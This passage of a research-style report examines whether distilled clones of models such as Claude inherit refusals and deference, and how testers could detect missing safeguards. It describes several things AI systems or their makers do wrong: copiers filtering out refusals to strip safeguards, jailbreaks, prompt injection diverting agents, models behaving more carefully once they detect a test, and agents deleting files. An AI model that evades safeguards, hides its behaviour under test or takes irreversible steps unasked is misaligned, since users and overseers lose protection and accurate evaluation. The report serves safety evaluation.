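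Such checks can also misrepresent the teacher. Suppose the teacher refuses a borderline request 60% of the time. Once the company deletes the refusals, every remaining example shows the teacher complying, so the clone learns to comply every time. Likewise, if the teacher asks before half of its irreversible steps and the company discards every task in which it asked, the remaining records show an agent that never asks. More queries don't help, because the check removes the same kind of answer from each new batch.

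There is some evidence that companies select prompts this way. Anthropic describes one that sent over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different method to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the company then ran a larger campaign with the methods that had worked. It also used thousands of failed attempts it had collected to avoid failing again.

Companies can also choose which model to copy. Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says that Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Even a perfect copy of a more permissive model has fewer refusals to learn.

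A clone trained on the teacher's scores, however, might pick up some of the teacher's preferences about safety without ever seeing a refusal. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, Zhipu had it score and filter training data, and Xiaomi had it assess the quality of answers. Whether a clone picks up Claude's safety preferences this way depends on the grading instructions. Those preferences would directly affect the scores if Claude were told to judge which answer is more responsible, but would have little effect if it were told to reward only working code.

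The company can then add safety training of its own. Suppose it collects 1,600 refusals from the teacher, its quality checks remove 99% of them, and its staff write 1,000 new ones. The final data contains 1,016 refusals, and more than 98% of them reflect the company's rules instead of the teacher's. The clone may refuse reliably but refuse different requests than the teacher does. If the company adds nothing, the clone has only the 16 refusals that passed the checks and whatever safety behaviour remains from its starting model.

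### What the accusers say about safeguards

Anthropic wrote in February that models made by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", meaning protections against uses such as developing biological weapons. In September it made the stronger claim that its safeguards "do not transfer". It gave no measurements of copied models to support either statement.

The September report also includes a finding from Anthropic's own distillation research that a clone can become more useful for dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because better general reasoning improves performance on nearly everything. If refusals don't spread in the same way, a clone trained on harmless answers would become more capable without becoming more likely to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic published no refusal rates from this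 research, so the published findings don't show how large any gap between capabilities and refusals is, or whether more queries would close it.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made their own allegations that month in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that copying was the core of their development strategy.

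The skills the agencies list for individual companies include legal work, mathematics, software engineering and customer-service dialogue. The executive summary mentions safeguards only as something the copiers evade, and does not address whether the clones have any.

The agencies write that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and other models to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025, months before GPT-5, so data from GPT-5 could have gone only into later versions.

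The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that US companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them (Hsiao 2026, *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*). If companies follow this advice, copiers will train on answers that ordinary customers never receive, and a clone may differ from its teacher as a result. The agencies say that copiers already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures, so copiers have another reason to discard unusual replies.

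### How the accused responded

DeepSeek previously said that it trained its V3 model on data collected from the web and did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI, according to Aaj TV's *US orders global warning about alleged AI thefts by DeepSeek*. That statement doesn't cover Claude or DeepSeek's later models. Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment for the same story.

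Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese technology.

The Chinese government rejected the accusations more directly. In July its commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to the summary accompanying a translation of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. After the agencies published their allegations, the ministry called them groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, KLKN-TV reported in *China hits back at US claims of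 'malicious' AI distillation*. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

These replies dispute whether copying took place and whether it was wrong. They don't discuss which safety behaviours the resulting models have.

### Safeguards outside the model

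Safeguards include more than a model's own behaviour. Anthropic looks for accounts connected to reselling networks, asks some users to prove their identity and bans those who don't. It also runs separate classifiers that detect copying, and blocks the requests they flag. None of these safeguards is part of the model that writes the replies, so a clone trained on those replies won't have them. Anthropic's statement that safeguards don't transfer is therefore true of account checks, but that doesn't show whether Claude's refusals are hard to copy.

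When a filter on dangerous subjects blocks a request, the customer may receive a standard message. A copier who trains a clone on such messages could teach it to refuse requests the filter would have blocked, but the messages don't show whether the original model would have refused. The copier could also build its own filter and account checks without querying the original model at all.

### Official tests of the accused companies' models

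The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several models from the accused companies. In September 2025 its parent agency, NIST, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get around refusals), compared with 8% for US reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Resisting such instructions is a form of deference, because text in an email has no authority to override the user. DeepSeek has since replaced the models in this evaluation.

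CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found more mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cybersecurity requests with a stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building attacks on known software flaws. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did, but less often than the other Chinese models. No publicly available attack diverted it from its user's task.

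Moonshot's Kimi K3 was no more cautious on long cybersecurity tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The evaluators switched off the US models' separate filters to measure those models' full abilities, so the results don't show how Kimi K3's refusals compare with those of publicly available US models.

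A clone would probably show GLM-5.2's pattern if it had learned to refuse alarming wording but not to recognise a dangerous task without it. The same pattern could also appear if a company wrote its own refusals for plain requests and neglected long tasks. To tell which happened, evaluators would need results from the starting model and from a control clone trained without Claude's answers, but the official tests include neither.

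CAISI tested safeguards on the US models with their separate filters switched on, and on the Chinese models without any filters, as they would run if someone downloaded them. This is a fair comparison of what users can get, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the models' own refusals and how much from the filters. CAISI adds that anyone who runs an open model can remove its refusals, so even perfectly copied refusals would offer limited protection.

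It is also unclear which copied data was used to train which model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, but Anthropic counted Zhipu's exchanges over 17 days in June and July, so some of them probably came too late to be used in training it. Anthropic links the campaign aimed at cybersecurity skills to a later model, GLM-5.3. The NSA, CISA and FBI list more than a dozen teacher models from several US companies for Moonshot. If Kimi K3 complies where Claude would refuse, it may have learned to do so from another teacher, Moonshot's own training or its starting model.

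A good result would be just as hard to trace to its source. GLM-5.2 could have learned to refuse malicious requests from Claude's answers, another teacher model or examples written by Z.ai's staff, and its refusal rate doesn't show which.

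## Checking which safety behaviours a clone lacks

A tester can find a missing refusal only by sending the clone a request that the teacher refuses. A tester who doesn't know which requests those are has to search for them, as the copier had to. If the copier's topic list left out 10 of the teacher's 100 kinds of refusal, a tester who uses the same list will miss the same 10 and find nothing wrong.

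### What a test with no failures proves

Suppose a clone fails on an unknown share *q* of ordinary queries, where a failure means answering a request that the teacher refuses. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* random queries is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

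A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, a rearrangement of the formula for finding a first refusal.

If a clone answers 1,000 queries without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. A clone that never refuses would still be well below that bound if only one query in 10,000 calls for a refusal. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes 3 million queries without a failure. If one failure turns up in *n* queries, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester needs about 4.7 million queries to show the same thing.

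The rule assumes that the queries are a random sample of the relevant traffic and that the tester recognises every failure. If an automatic judge misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

OpenAI researchers have run tests on nearly this scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. They also checked about 700,000 samples of real use after GPT-5.4's release for new kinds of misbehaviour. The rule of three would give a bound of 1 in 233,000 for a sample that size, but their detection threshold was 1 in 35,000 because they assumed that an audit would reliably detect a new behaviour only after ten examples, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once.

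Their counts also help check the trigger rates assumed so far. Automatic graders found disallowed sexual content in about 1 in 900 of GPT-5.4's replies and disallowed content about self-harm in about 1 in 27,000. If most of these replies answered requests that called for a refusal, such requests must be at least as common as the replies. In that case, an overall trigger rate of 1 in 10,000 is probably too low for ChatGPT, although it may be reasonable for a single subject.

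A tester can avoid most of the 3 million queries by testing inside the trigger region. If the trigger rate is 1 in 10,000 and the clone fails on at most 1% of queries in the region, its overall failure rate is at most 1 in a million. Showing that the clone meets the 1% limit takes 300 queries without a failure, provided they are a random sample of the region. Queries drawn from a topic list that covers 90 of 100 equally common kinds of refusal are not such a sample, because the clone could fail on all of the other 10 kinds. Its overall failure rate would then be 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit of 1 in a million.

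### A good copy that nobody can certify

A learner can need far fewer labels to find an accurate rule than to prove that the rule is accurate. *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning* (Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan, 2010) distinguishes these two label counts. Let *h<sub>t</sub>* be the learner's rule after *t* labels, er(*h<sub>t</sub>*) its error rate and 1 − δ the required confidence.

- The sample complexity is the number of labels after which P(er(*h<sub>t</sub>*) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ. The learner's rule is good enough, whether or not the learner knows it.
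- The verifiable sample complexity is the number of labels after which the learner can also report a bound ε̂<sub>*t*</sub> on its own error, with P(er(*h<sub>t</sub>*) ≤ ε̂<sub>*t*</sub> ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Their example is a line whose points are labelled "yes" inside one interval and "no" everywhere else. Suppose the interval covers 1% of the line and the error limit ε is 1 in a million. The learner asks for the labels of random points until it gets a "yes", which takes about 100 labels. It then finds each end of the interval by binary search, which takes about 20 labels per end. It has a good answer after about 140 labels.

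Suppose there is no interval, and the right answer is "no" everywhere. A learner that starts with this guess is correct before it requests any labels. But to prove that its error is at most 1 in a million, it has to rule out a "yes" interval in each of a million short stretches of the line, and one label checks only one stretch. The learner therefore needs labels from a large share of the stretches.

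Balcan and colleagues prove that for any class of rules with a finite VC dimension, whichever rule is correct, some active learner needs a number of labels that grows more slowly than 1/ε as the target error rate ε shrinks. The theorem holds the correct rule fixed as ε shrinks and assumes that the labels contain no errors. The learner still has to find a first input labelled "yes", which can take many queries when such inputs are rare.

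Checking a clone is a problem of the same form, where "yes" means that the clone and teacher disagree on a query. If the clone is perfectly faithful, the answer is "no" for every query, which is the hardest case to prove. A copier could use 1,100 prompts from a complete topic list to make a clone that reproduces all 100 kinds of refusal. Someone who doesn't trust the list would need 3 million ordinary queries to show that the clone's failure rate is below 1 in a million, so certifying the clone could take thousands of times as many queries as making it. But a single prompt can show that a clone lacks a refusal if the teacher always refuses that prompt and the clone never does.

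Prior knowledge makes an answer easier to verify. A learner that knows an interval exists can verify its answer with about as many labels as it took to find that answer. A tester would need equivalent knowledge, such as a guarantee from the teacher's developer that the list of subjects the teacher refuses is complete.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Even a failure rate of 1 in a million matters for a popular model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, such a failure would occur about 2,500 times daily. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to estimate low rates without millions of samples.

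One approach, importance sampling, deliberately draws too many of the inputs likely to cause a failure and then corrects for this. If *u*(*x*) is the usual probability of input *x*, *v*(*x*) its probability in the altered sample, and *B*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim v}\left[\frac{u(x)}{v(x)}\,B(x)\right].$$

Suppose a tester makes a group of dangerous requests 1,000 times as common as usual, and the clone fails on 1% of the altered sample. The tester divides that rate by 1,000 to correct for the oversampling, so these requests add about 1 in 100,000 to the clone's failure rate in ordinary use.

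Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this approach with methods that fit a distribution to a model's internal activity or logits and extrapolate to rare events. They estimated how often each of three tiny language models would rank a chosen token first on eight kinds of artificial input. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples for each kind of input, ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and the better of the two extrapolation methods also clearly beat ordinary sampling.

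Importance sampling still has to find inputs that cause the behaviour, so it would fail if only a secret password triggered it. Wu and Hilton think extrapolation might avoid this problem because it needs no example of the failure. Their experiments tested only single-token outputs, on inputs whose tokens were chosen independently, which is very different from a conversation about a dangerous subject.

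In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) continued this work with small models. They point out that importance sampling often estimates the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero, because it never finds an input that produces them. Their extrapolation method did better on most models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, and someone checking a clone for missing safeguards would usually prefer to overestimate.

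Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that a test hasn't yet produced. For each prompt, they measure the probability *p<sub>x</sub>* that the model shows the behaviour, which can be well above zero even if no sampled reply shows it. They convert this into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p<sub>x</sub>*). If *Q*(*n*) is the score that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

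$$\ln\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,Q(n) + b.$$

The researchers fitted *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line to larger *n*. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value.

They also tested choices related to deference, such as whether a model would accept a change that temporarily shut it down. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under up to 100,000 different sets of instructions. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the undesired answer were off by 0.05 on average. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what it does during a task.

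The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and the later prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. The method also depends on risk rising gradually across prompts. It would pick up a trend in a clone that becomes less reliable as requests become more dangerous, but a clone that fails on one isolated subject might show no trend until a prompt covered that subject.

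More recent methods mostly need access to the model's parameters or internal activity. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. It samples from a version of the model with weakened refusals and corrects for the difference, which takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues use the model's internal activity to decide which half-written replies to continue. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods from statistical physics to the same kind of problem.

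*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates the rate of failures spread across many prompts by concentrating sampling on the inputs that a model most often gets wrong. For error rates of 0.1% to 0.01%, its estimates have a relative standard error of about 1%. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million queries to reach that precision at 0.01%.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate tiny probabilities using only a model's replies. They split each one into a chain of larger probabilities. For example, if a tenth of prompts reach one level of severity, a tenth of those reach the next, and so on, then one prompt in a million reaches the sixth level. They made estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

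They measured excessively long and repetitive replies, where a tester can see a model getting closer to the extreme. A tester may get no such warning of a missing refusal. Their probabilities are also for artificially generated prompts, so they are useful for comparing models but don't show how often users would see the behaviour.

A clone is hard to compare with a commercial teacher because testers can usually study the teacher only through its replies, whereas they can use any of these methods on a clone whose parameters are public.

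### Which behaviours clones are likely to lack

The table combines how hard each behaviour is to find with how hard its rule is to learn. The last column separates evidence about clones from predictions based on theory.

| Behaviour | How often queries trigger it | Are the triggers public? | How complex is the rule? | Why clones might lack it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | Seldom, varying by subject | Mostly | Simple | Evidence that clones lose refusals their starting models had |
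| Borderline refusals | Seldom | Subjects mostly, exact boundaries only partly | Detailed, and the teacher's answers may vary | Some evidence of misplaced boundaries, but little comparison with a teacher |
| Deference | Seldom in short chats, more often in long tasks | Mostly | Simple for stopping, complex for irreversible steps | Mainly theory, with some evidence about deletion |
| Tail-case judgments | Very rarely for each case, unknown overall | No | A list of exceptions where cases share no principle | Mainly theory |
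| Consistency under rewording | Whenever users reword a sensitive request | Subjects mostly, wordings too numerous to list | Simple if the clone responds to meaning, otherwise a long list | Theory, plus evidence from ordinary chat models |

The evidence of loss is strongest for plain refusals, but most of it concerns refusals that training removed. Budathoki and colleagues measured such losses, and *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models before and after distillation. Refusals of risky questions fell significantly, with the largest drop for questions involving discrimination. But the rate of harmful replies also fell for most of the models, so a clone that refuses less often doesn't necessarily give harmful replies more often.

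Clones may refuse plainly harmful requests yet answer less obvious harmful ones or refuse harmless ones. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter clone of DeepSeek-R1 on requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines scattered pieces of text. Two versions with extra safety training did better but didn't refuse such requests reliably. They also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 1.6% for the original clone. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) treats learning which requests to refuse within a subject as a different problem from learning to refuse broad categories of harm.

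The agents that inherited a habit of deleting things show that training can change how a clone handles irreversible steps, but not whether clones fail to learn good deference from a careful teacher. The prediction that clones will lack the harder parts of deference is based mostly on how many situations those parts depend on.

*DART* (2026) gives some support to the prediction about tail cases. It trained a student model to judge when differences between demographic groups justify different treatment. The student learned to reason about such questions but didn't acquire the unstated constraints that kept the teacher's answers safe. The paper hypothesises that distillation may transfer explicit knowledge of a task but lose implicit limits on behaviour. The Imprinting results partly contradict this, since those clones picked up a general reluctance to cause harm.

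Rewording a harmful question can drastically change how even an ordinary model responds. Angell and colleagues had another model produce 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful reply was below 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. They didn't compare clones with teachers. A clone that learned to react to alarming words would probably be less consistent than its teacher, but a teacher may be so inconsistent that there is little consistent behaviour to copy.

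### Comparing three models on the same prompts

To tell which of the teacher's refusals a clone copied, a tester has to compare the clone with the teacher and the starting model on the same prompts, including harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. Six combinations of results are especially informative.

| Teacher | Starting model | Clone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Training added the refusal |
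| Refuses | Answers | Answers | The clone didn't learn the refusal |
| Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | The clone kept or relearned the refusal |
| Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Training removed the refusal |
| Answers | Answers | Refuses | Training made the clone too cautious |
| Answers | Refuses | Refuses | The clone kept its starting model's boundary |

Jahan and Sun's medical clone shows why comparing a clone with only its teacher or only its starting model can mislead. On their 50 harmful prompts, the first comparison would suggest that the clone failed to copy its teacher's safety, and the second would not show that the teacher was less safe than the starting model.

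A tester can't estimate the missing result from a model's general ability either. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that the safety gap between teachers and students wasn't proportional to a model's size or capability.

The comparison should go prompt by prompt, because averages can hide disagreements. If teacher and clone each refuse 90 of 100 prompts, they may still disagree on 20 of them. Each prompt also needs several replies, because a tester who samples only one from each model could mistake chance for a difference in behaviour. In Angell and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful questions, but 74.0% of the questions got at least one harmful reply in 10,000 random replies each. Repeating prompts with the teacher also shows how consistent its own replies are.

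Prompts that the starting model already refuses can't show whether the clone gained a refusal by copying. If the teacher refuses every harmful prompt in the test and the starting model already refuses 90% of them, only the remaining 10% are useful for this. To show with 95% confidence that the clone refuses at least 95% of those, the tester needs about 60 such prompts without a failure, so about 600 harmful prompts in total. Even then, the clone's maker may have added those refusals with its own safety training. A control clone would help to distinguish added refusals from copied ones.

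Prompts written for a test can't cover tail cases nobody has imagined, so testers also need real conversations. Williams and colleagues' method would suit this comparison because all three models could continue the same conversation openings. Outsiders could take these openings from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions of misbehaviour rates based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's recent private data. If a model had no failures in 100,000 conversations, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 in 33,000 on its failure rate.

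A model is also less likely to detect a test that uses real conversations. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a clone detects tests and behaves more carefully in them, it may appear to have safety behaviours that it doesn't show to users.

Testing deference requires giving the models tools and tasks with consequences. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the results of tool calls, using the original records and a copy of the code the agent was working on. When another model tried to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. A tester could use such a simulation to see which of the three models asks before deleting a file, without risking real files.

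This comparison requires the starting model. Testers can get it if the clone began as a public model and its maker says which one. If a company started from its own private model, outsiders can compare only the clone and the teacher, so they can't tell whether the clone never learned a missing refusal or lost it in training.
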